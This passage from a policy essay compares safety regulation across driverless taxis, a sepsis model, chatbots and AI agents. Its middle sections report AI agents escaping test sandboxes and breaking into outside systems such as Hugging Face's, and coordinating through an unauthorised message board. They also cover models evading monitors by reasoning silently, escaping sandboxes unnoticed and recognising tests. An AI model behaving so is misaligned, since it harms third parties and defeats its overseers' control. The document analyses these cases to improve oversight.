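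The result for serious injuries depends on far fewer events, about three crashes when 58 were expected. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would reduce the advantage only from 95% to 90%.

Rare harms also take longer to measure. If a new fleet were exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, its chance of driving *m* million miles without an injury crash would be e^(−3.77*m*), which falls to 5% at about 800,000 miles. For serious injuries, with a human rate of 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would need about 14 million miles without one to provide equally strong evidence. A regulator that wants proof before a launch will therefore have to accept simulation or allow a limited trial.

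Waymo compares itself with the average human driver, who is also easier to beat than the UN's competent driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's lead over the average is so large that it might well beat the competent driver too on city streets, but its figures don't show that. They also don't show that ISO 21448 or any other standard caused the result, which may be due to good engineers, heavy investment or fear of losing its permits.

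### Freeways, recalls and the limits of crash figures

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where its cars had safety problems in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo traced the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

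Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events, then changed the software. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update. Up to this point, the process resembled patching in cybersecurity, with the advantage that Waymo owned every car, so it did not have to wait for customers to install the update.

Incidents continued after the update meant to prevent them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another incident that week, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing the traffic behind them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the update reduced the rate of such incidents without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

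California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway service in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

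On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final repair for that problem by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, a problem for which Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

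Waymo said that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, so a regulator that tracked only injury crashes would have missed the problem. The department was right to act on near misses, because the first injury could have been the death of a road worker. An average across all miles can also hide a danger to one small group, just as a combined bias score can hide bias in one job.

Waymo's school bus recall raised the same doubt about repairs. In the recall, filed in December 2025, Waymo said it had fixed software that let its cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA was examining in November 2026 happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the fix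 was adequate. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is separately examining the incidents in Austin.

Traffic cones, officers' hand signals and buses with flashing lights all involve people and institutions, so the sociotechnical account of how harm arises holds even on the road. But it is a stronger argument against standards for isolated components than against standards in general. A standard that covers the whole vehicle in its setting can deal with such events, as long as someone keeps watching the road and has the authority to act.

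### A sepsis warning that did worse in use

Hospitals are almost as well defined a setting as city streets, but an earlier warning system used in them received much less outside scrutiny. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, offered a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model despite little public, independent evidence of its accuracy.

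In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63.

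The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, at the threshold the hospital used. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays to find the other 843, or about eight stays with alerts for each case found. Staff who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore them, so a count of correct alerts could overstate how many patients the model helps.

Epic objected that hospitals have to adjust the model before using it, and later reworked it so that hospitals could train it on their own patients. The objection is partly fair, since one hospital's result may not apply to another, but it also implies that Epic's own figures were a poor guide to how the model would perform for a buyer. Local testing would have exposed the problem without any agreement about social values, although doctors would first have had to agree on a definition of sepsis.

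US rules have since focused on disclosure. Starting in January 2025, a federal health-technology rule required developers of certified record systems to tell hospitals how their predictive tools were designed and tested, including any outside validation, but it did not set a minimum accuracy. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. A hospital would be wise to require the same disclosures in its contract, along with a trial on its own records before nurses receive any alerts.

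### Chatbots that anyone can use for anything

People use general-purpose chatbots in more varied ways than systems confined to a defined setting, such as mapped streets or a hospital ward. One person asks for help with a CV, while a lonely teenager talks to the same product for hours every night. Developers usually test for prohibited answers, but a test of single questions would miss failures that emerge over long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that a model's safety training can become less effective as a conversation grows longer.

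Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of young users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product's design was defective.

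In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms of use. Car makers are less able to use that defence, because the law expects them to allow for ordinary abuse of a vehicle even where a contract forbids it. It is at least as foreseeable that a distressed teenager will ignore the terms of use as that a driver will stop watching the road.

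Regulators have acted on companion chatbots under laws written for other purposes. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the app's maker €5 million, finding that the company had lacked effective age checks and a proper legal basis for using personal data. These findings concern privacy and don't establish how many users the app harmed. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit their effects on children. The orders requested evidence and were not findings against the companies.

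Companies changed their products as the lawsuits mounted. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children that the chatbot is a machine. Inspectors can easily check the reminder, but it may do little for a child who already knows this. The law also lets injured users sue, which gives companies a stronger reason to look for harms the law does not list.

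None of these steps enforced a technical standard for how a chatbot should behave over a long conversation with a person in crisis. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, was available from December 2023, but a company could meet it and still lack a suitable test of how its chatbot behaves in such conversations.

Such a test might have caught the sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the influence of the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

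OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial of the update had given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the update. It later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. A change to the model caused the problem, and withdrawing the update removed that change for every user, which counts against the view that work on the model is irrelevant. But users' approval was a bad measure of whether the product was good for them, and the update would have passed a standard that relied on satisfaction scores.

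The scale of possible harm is also hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in crisis anyway, so the figure does not show whether the chatbot made them safer or put them in more danger. Waymo can compare its crashes with police records of human driving, but chatbot companies have no comparable record of what happens to similar people who use a different product or none.

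### What separates the cases

The four cases differ less in whether they have an attacker than in what outsiders can observe and stop.

| Case | Bounded use | Agreed outcome | Incident data | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Yes, by place and road type | Largely: injuries and traffic violations | Compulsory crash reports | State permit authorities; NHTSA through recalls |
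| Sepsis warnings | Yes, hospital patients | Yes, once doctors define sepsis | Patient records, if someone studies them | Each hospital |
| AI-made sexual images | No | Largely: lack of consent | Incomplete reports from victims | Platforms and courts, but not for copies of published models |
| General chatbots | No | Partly: deaths, but not unhealthy dependence | Mostly inside the companies | The company; regulators in limited cases |

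Testers know which situations to try when a system's use is bounded, and people will accept a test's result if they have agreed on the outcome to measure. Incident data then show whether the test predicted anything. If it did not, the power to stop deployment matters. In Waymo's case, ISO 21448 provided a method for finding dangers, but a state agency imposed the consequence through its control over a permit. Without that power, California residents would have had to rely on Waymo to halt the service a second time.

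Legislators can create some of these conditions. They could require chatbot companies to offer children a separate product with a narrower purpose and a limit on session length. Doctors could define acceptable responses to a user in crisis, and independent testers could simulate conversations that last for hours. Legislators could also require companies to report deaths and serious injuries that families link to a chatbot, much as car companies report crashes. Investigators could use these reports to decide which cases to examine, though the reports would not prove that the chatbot was to blame.

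A regulator could also have the power to order a company to withdraw a version of a model. OpenAI's reversal took only days because the company runs the model on its own servers, so withdrawal would be practical for most commercial chatbots, but it would not work for a model that people have already downloaded. The hiring tool's vendor could limit the licence to shop work and refuse to renew it for a care home that ignored the limit. Checking whether the tool was safe for choosing carers would require records linking each hiring decision to what later happened to the residents, and no home has a reason to keep those unless an inspector asks for them.

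## Handling AI agents that act without instruction

An AI agent can behave like an intruder without being told to. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing how well the agents could hack. Although no adversary was involved, the damage was the kind that security teams deal with every day, and many of the same defences apply.

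### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices address control incidents, in which one or more agents take significant actions that break their operator's limits without being directed to by the operator or an attacker. These limits can be implicit, so an agent could break one by accessing the payroll even if nobody had told it not to. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

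A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident is caused by an AI system. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another firm's server, its operator has a control incident and the other firm has a cybersecurity incident. Other control incidents involve no break-in, such as when an agent moves machinery, writes to strangers or makes a payment without permission.

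The source of an agent's action determines where a company should look for the cause. Prompt injection falls outside the definition, so if it leads an agent to pay a forged invoice, the company should look for the sender. If the agent moves money between accounts on its own initiative to finish a task sooner, the company should examine the agent's instructions, permissions and training.

The two categories overlap. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, so an agent that breaks its operator's security policy could fall under both. A company's existing duties to report security incidents may therefore apply.

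The NSA (2026) announced the practices with a narrower description that covers only actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on the announcement might ignore an agent that got into the company's own systems and did no harm. The full definition is better because a company can learn from a harmless escape before another one does damage. But the guidance leaves severity scores for future work, so two companies could still disagree about which actions are "significant", and a regulator could learn little from comparing their reported incident counts.

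### Which practices are new

The practices build on NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents, Special Publication 800-61. Nelson (2026) writes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the guide dates to 2004, had a forerunner in 1991, and was last revised in 2025. The October guidance also refers readers to matching entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

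The practice on technical controls borrows the most from existing security guidance, which nine of its ten steps cite. These nine include giving agents only the access they need, blocking all network addresses except those on an approved list, and building a way to stop agents quickly. The remaining step is to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope and limits of their task. Unlike a firewall, an agent might act on an explanation of its purpose.

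Some of the borrowed steps include new measures for AI agents. Operators should restrict how agents communicate with one another and look for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They should also expect that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes.

| Stage | Practice | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Mostly cybersecurity; written task limits and controls on contact between agents are new |
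| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Cybersecurity, including drills; severity criteria for agents are new |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Cybersecurity |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Adapted, since the monitor may itself be an AI model |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Cybersecurity; an agent's written reasoning is a new kind of evidence |
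| Respond | 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Cybersecurity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting agents | Largely new |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Cybersecurity |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | Cybersecurity, applied to a new kind of incident |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Cybersecurity |

The operator has a large advantage over the victim of an ordinary break-in because it owns the agent. It can stop the agent and read a record of everything the agent did. But the operator usually wants to run the same agent again, whereas a bank wouldn't let a hacker back in. So the operator has to restore the damaged servers and also establish that the agent won't get out a second time.

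### OpenAI's escaped agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known control incident so far. In July 2026, agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident predates the guidance, but the five stages are useful for analyzing it.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. Switching them off is a sensible way to measure ability, but it makes the sandbox much more important. According to OpenAI, the models got around the isolation while trying to solve the tests. An unreleased research model carried out much of the escape, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

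**Detect.** There were warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. In May, agents used an internal system to communicate with one another in ways OpenAI had not expected, and in early July they compromised that system and caused an outage. Under the October definition, the July event would probably count as a control incident by itself. OpenAI later concluded that the guardrails it uses for its products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable detector but had not used it in these tests. A standard could require at least as much monitoring for tests as for products.

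OpenAI noticed the unexpected behaviour and responded by investigating. It found that the agents had also used login details that other organisations had left publicly exposed, so it needed to contact those organisations as well as Hugging Face. Without good records of what the agents did, OpenAI might not have known whom to tell.

**Recover.** OpenAI's plan includes tighter network access, more confined test environments, regular automated security tests and better alerts. An auditor could check all of these. The plan also includes training changes intended to make OpenAI's models less likely to act this way, but these are much harder to check.

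OpenAI published its account on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that OpenAI had engaged the reviewers to answer specific questions, not to carry out a full investigation of the root cause. By contrast, US accident investigators can examine how Waymo's cars behave around school buses without Waymo engaging them.

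By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Such an exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but it is harder to defend when an experiment reaches someone else's servers.

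### Two other ways for a test to go wrong

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude therefore had no barrier to break through, unlike OpenAI's agents. Anthropic discovered the mistake only afterwards.

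Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) picked out by an initial scan, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

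The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's monitoring failed at the time, but the company had kept good enough records to find the incident eventually, and it notified everyone affected. A standard could require companies to report how long each incident went unnoticed. It could also require a simple check before every test that the sandbox cannot reach an outside address. That check would very likely have prevented all four incidents.

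Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave an AI agent internet access during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked the agent, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

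The network in the British test worked exactly as planned, and only the agent's own behaviour kept it within the task. This is the more worrying case for ordinary use, because an agent that books travel or researches suppliers cannot work without access to outside systems. The 21% figure does not apply to such agents, because the testers had asked for hacking and had run the model without its usual safeguards.

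Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents and the British one to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The first fault is motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward a convenient conclusion, and the second is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better network checks would address the security failure but leave both faults in place.

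### Why an auditor can test a sandbox but not a model's aims

An auditor can test a sandbox much as they would test a payment limit. They can run a hostile program inside it, try to reach forbidden systems, and time how long the operator takes to shut the program down. The result doesn't depend on any particular model's goals.

Passing an audit does not guarantee that a sandbox will stay secure. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw, which a check for known flaws would have missed. The auditor should therefore test the sandbox with attackers at least as capable as the agents it has to contain. The October guidance recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI systems only where an out-of-control test could not harm critical systems.

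A model's aims are whatever it tends to pursue across many situations, including those its makers never tried. No existing method identifies these aims from the model's weights reliably enough to support a certificate. Testers can only observe what the model does in a sample of situations, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

Suppose a model breaks its limits once in every 1,000 tasks, but only when it doesn't recognise a test. If it never recognised tests, 10,000 of them would reveal about ten failures. If it recognised 99% of them, only 100 tests would be informative, and the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.999^100, or about 90%. The model would probably pass, and then break its limits about 1,000 times in its first million real tasks. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often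 than the company believes.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

In that August report, Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It argues in part that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If a model did have bad aims in most situations and nobody knew, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the models not having such aims.

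Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

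This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. The finding resembles one from 2025, when METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. METR thought the model could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that the evaluations would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

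Limited capability is a good reason not to worry about today's model, but the next one may be more capable. Any approval based on a model's limits should therefore list the capabilities the auditors assumed it lacked, and should lapse when a new model has them.

Outsiders may also be unable to check the auditor's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Companies also keep the details of cybersecurity audits confidential, but anyone can read the standard they passed. No comparable standard exists for a model's aims, so when the evidence is secret, readers have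 to trust METR's judgement.

### Monitoring is getting harder

If nobody can certify how a model will behave, companies have to detect misbehavior as it happens. They commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, its written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for Britain's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

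*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check steps the model never writes down. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

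The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

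These tests measure what a model can do when someone orders it to escape and its usual safeguards are off, not how often it would try on its own. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This is encouraging because it suggests that a strong sandbox both makes escape harder and forces the agent to do more that a monitor can notice.

Developers expect the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It found that base models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down, and that training by reward and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. It calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easily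 a monitor can catch a model. Eleven weeks before the paper, OpenAI had named closer monitoring of written reasoning as one of its remedies for the Hugging Face incident. That may work for current models, but a standard that required only this monitoring would become less effective as models become more intelligent.

The October guidance includes validating monitors among its ten practices, but there is no settled way to do it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits. A standard could start by requiring companies to stage unannounced incidents and publish the share that the monitor detects. They would have to repeat this test for every new model.

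### The people on the receiving end

In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes has relevant experience and a commercial interest, since he works in the security industry, which sells help to companies that suffer break-ins.

The guidance is written for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, and everything in it is voluntary. A firm in Hugging Face's position would find little in it about what to do itself, and could not insist that the agent's operator follow any of it. The complaint is therefore fair as a description of whom the guidance serves. It is too strong if it means that victims were left out, because one practice is to coordinate with affected parties and another includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

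SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, has a self-check that asks whether a firm's incident plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the firm owes its own customers. Few firms can work out what to request on their own, because the agent's operator holds the best evidence of what the agent did. A binding standard could require operators to publish an emergency contact and to give victims the relevant records within a day or two. An auditor could test both requirements by calling the contact and staging a request for records.

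## Putting standards into law and certification

A requirement such as providing an emergency contact for people harmed by an AI agent is voluntary until a law, contract or court makes it binding. Governments have tried several ways to do this for AI. The European Union presumes that a company following an approved standard complies with parts of its AI Act. Some US states offer a defence in court to companies that follow a recognised framework, while others only require companies to publish which standards they use.

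### How a European standard gains legal force

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. The vendor of the hiring tool must manage the risks to applicants, look for bias in its data, and make the tool accurate and secure enough for its purpose, but the Act gives no figures. The EU leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which come about in five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards on particular topics.
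2. A committee of experts, most of them sent by national standards bodies, drafts each standard.
3. The national bodies collect public comments, the committee revises the draft, and the bodies vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

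The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the vendor has followed a cited security standard and an inspector still doubts that the hiring tool is secure, the inspector has to show that the tool does not comply with the law. A vendor that did not follow the standard may still comply, but it has to prove this by other means, which may cost a small vendor more than following the standard.

For most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the company assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the product before it goes on sale. A vague standard is therefore riskier here than in a scheme with outside testers, because the company is the first to interpret the standard and benefits from reading it generously.

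### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service timeline last updated in October 2026, records delays in the standards for high-risk systems. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and also missed the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in June 2025.

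The duties for systems such as hiring tools were due to apply from August 2026. In June the European Parliament approved amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were missing. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presented the changes as simplification that kept the Act's main provisions.

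Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who supports those demands could still agree that the EU has only gained time, since a postponement helps only if the committees finish before it ends.

The postponement also creates a bad incentive, because companies whose staff help write a standard gain time whenever it is late. Even without deliberate stalling, a committee member whose employer isn't pressing for the standard will put other work first. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver, and a credible plan to use that power would give companies a reason to hurry.

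One standard has reached the last step. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286, a quality management standard, in the Official Journal. The hiring tool's vendor can now gain a presumption that its internal procedures are in order, but no cited standard yet specifies how to judge whether the tool itself is secure or fair.

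### Comparing the security, risk and bias standards

If standards work better against attacks than against harms from design, the committee should have found its cybersecurity standard easier to write than its standards on risk management and bias.

| Standard | Start of work | Status | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | By September 2024 | Cited in October 2026 | Whether the company runs the required processes |
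| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | November 2024 | Public comment from May 2026 | Whether a safeguard achieves a given security goal |
| prEN 18228, risk management | April 2024 | Draft dated June 2026 | Whether the company set and applied its own criteria |
| prEN 18283, bias | By September 2024 | Public comment from October 2026 | Whether the company kept to the measures and tolerances it chose |

The cybersecurity draft took 18 months to reach public comment, and the risk management draft about two years. The bias draft came last. This order supports the claim only weakly. A few months' difference between groups of volunteers could have many causes, and even the cybersecurity draft went out for comment more than eight months late, according to iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN 18282*.

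The contents of the two drafts are better evidence. DIN describes the cybersecurity draft as giving "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. That draft covers inputs designed to make a model err and attacks on confidentiality. The risk management draft covers threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires each company to write its own criteria for acceptable risk. The committee had been aware of the question since at least September 2024, when ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation, reported that a group was already working on risk acceptability. Two years later the draft still contained no acceptable levels.

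The committee could therefore agree on how to judge a defence but not on how much harm to accept. Even the security criteria depend on a goal that somebody has to choose. A tester might use them to show that a filter stops 990 of 1,000 hidden instructions, but whether the ten that get through are too many depends on what the model can do if it follows them.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products such as routers, browsers and smart door locks, offers another comparison. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the request for standards to February 2025 and the first publication to 18 November 2026, 21 months later. The first AI standard took about three years. Security committees had decades of earlier standards to draw on, which probably explains much of the difference.

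That first cybersecurity standard sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of support. More than 30 later standards will set detailed requirements for particular products. In both fields, the committees first finished a document about how companies should organise their work. Such documents are easier to agree on, so a regulator that needs results should not take their completion as a sign that the rest will follow soon.

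### The code of practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It points companies to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in about ten months and finished in July 2025. EPRS notes that signing the code does not give companies a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. The code has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules on these models became enforceable, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

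The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and contains ten commitments. Under the security commitment, a company states which attackers it means to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. It then protects the weights of unreleased models against these attackers by keeping a register of where the weights are stored, restricting access to them, encrypting them and bringing in outside reviewers.

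The safety commitments instead start with a company working out how its model might contribute to biological weapons, large cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation or a loss of human control. The company tests the model, sorts the results into risk tiers it has defined itself, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its safeguards must be appropriate to the risk.

| Commitment | What an inspector can check |
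|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights | Most of it, by examining the register and encryption and by trying to steal the weights |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on their kind | The dates, once somebody has discovered the incident |
| Test the model for serious risks | That the tests took place, but not that they would catch every danger |
| Accept only risks within tiers set in advance | Whether the company kept to its own tiers |
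| Assign responsibility for risk | Who holds each role, and with what staff and budget |
| Promote a "healthy risk culture" | Very little |

DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's technology department, shows how far interpretation can help. It examines the commitment on responsibility, which requires companies to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It offers a detailed checklist for these roles, which an inspector could use to find out whether anyone outside the product team checks that team's work. Culture is harder to inspect, because staff who know that an inspector is coming can describe a healthy culture even if they don't have one.

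The security commitment is easier to check overall, but not only because it concerns attackers. Incident deadlines also cover accidents, and an inspector can verify them by comparing dates. Commitments are hardest to check when a company decides for itself what counts as enough. Companies also have some of that freedom when they choose which attackers to plan for. A company that plans only for criminals can meet its stated goal and still have its weights stolen by an intelligence service.

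### Ohio's safe harbour

US states have usually worked through liability instead. A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named standard or framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 was the model for many later ones, including those in Utah, Connecticut and Iowa. If hackers steal personal data from a business and the victims sue it for poor security, the Ohio law gives the business a defence if it had and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, Special Publication 800-53 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. What counts as reasonable depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and its resources.

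Whether this improves security depends on how well courts can distinguish a working programme from one that exists only on paper. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $10 million in claims, an average of $200,000 a year. A working programme costs $80,000 a year and halves the chance of a breach. Written policies that nobody reads cost $20,000 a year and leave the chance unchanged. The table gives the firm's average yearly cost.

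| Firm's choice | No safe harbour | Courts accept the binder | Courts demand a working programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Binder of policies | $220,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Working programme | $180,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

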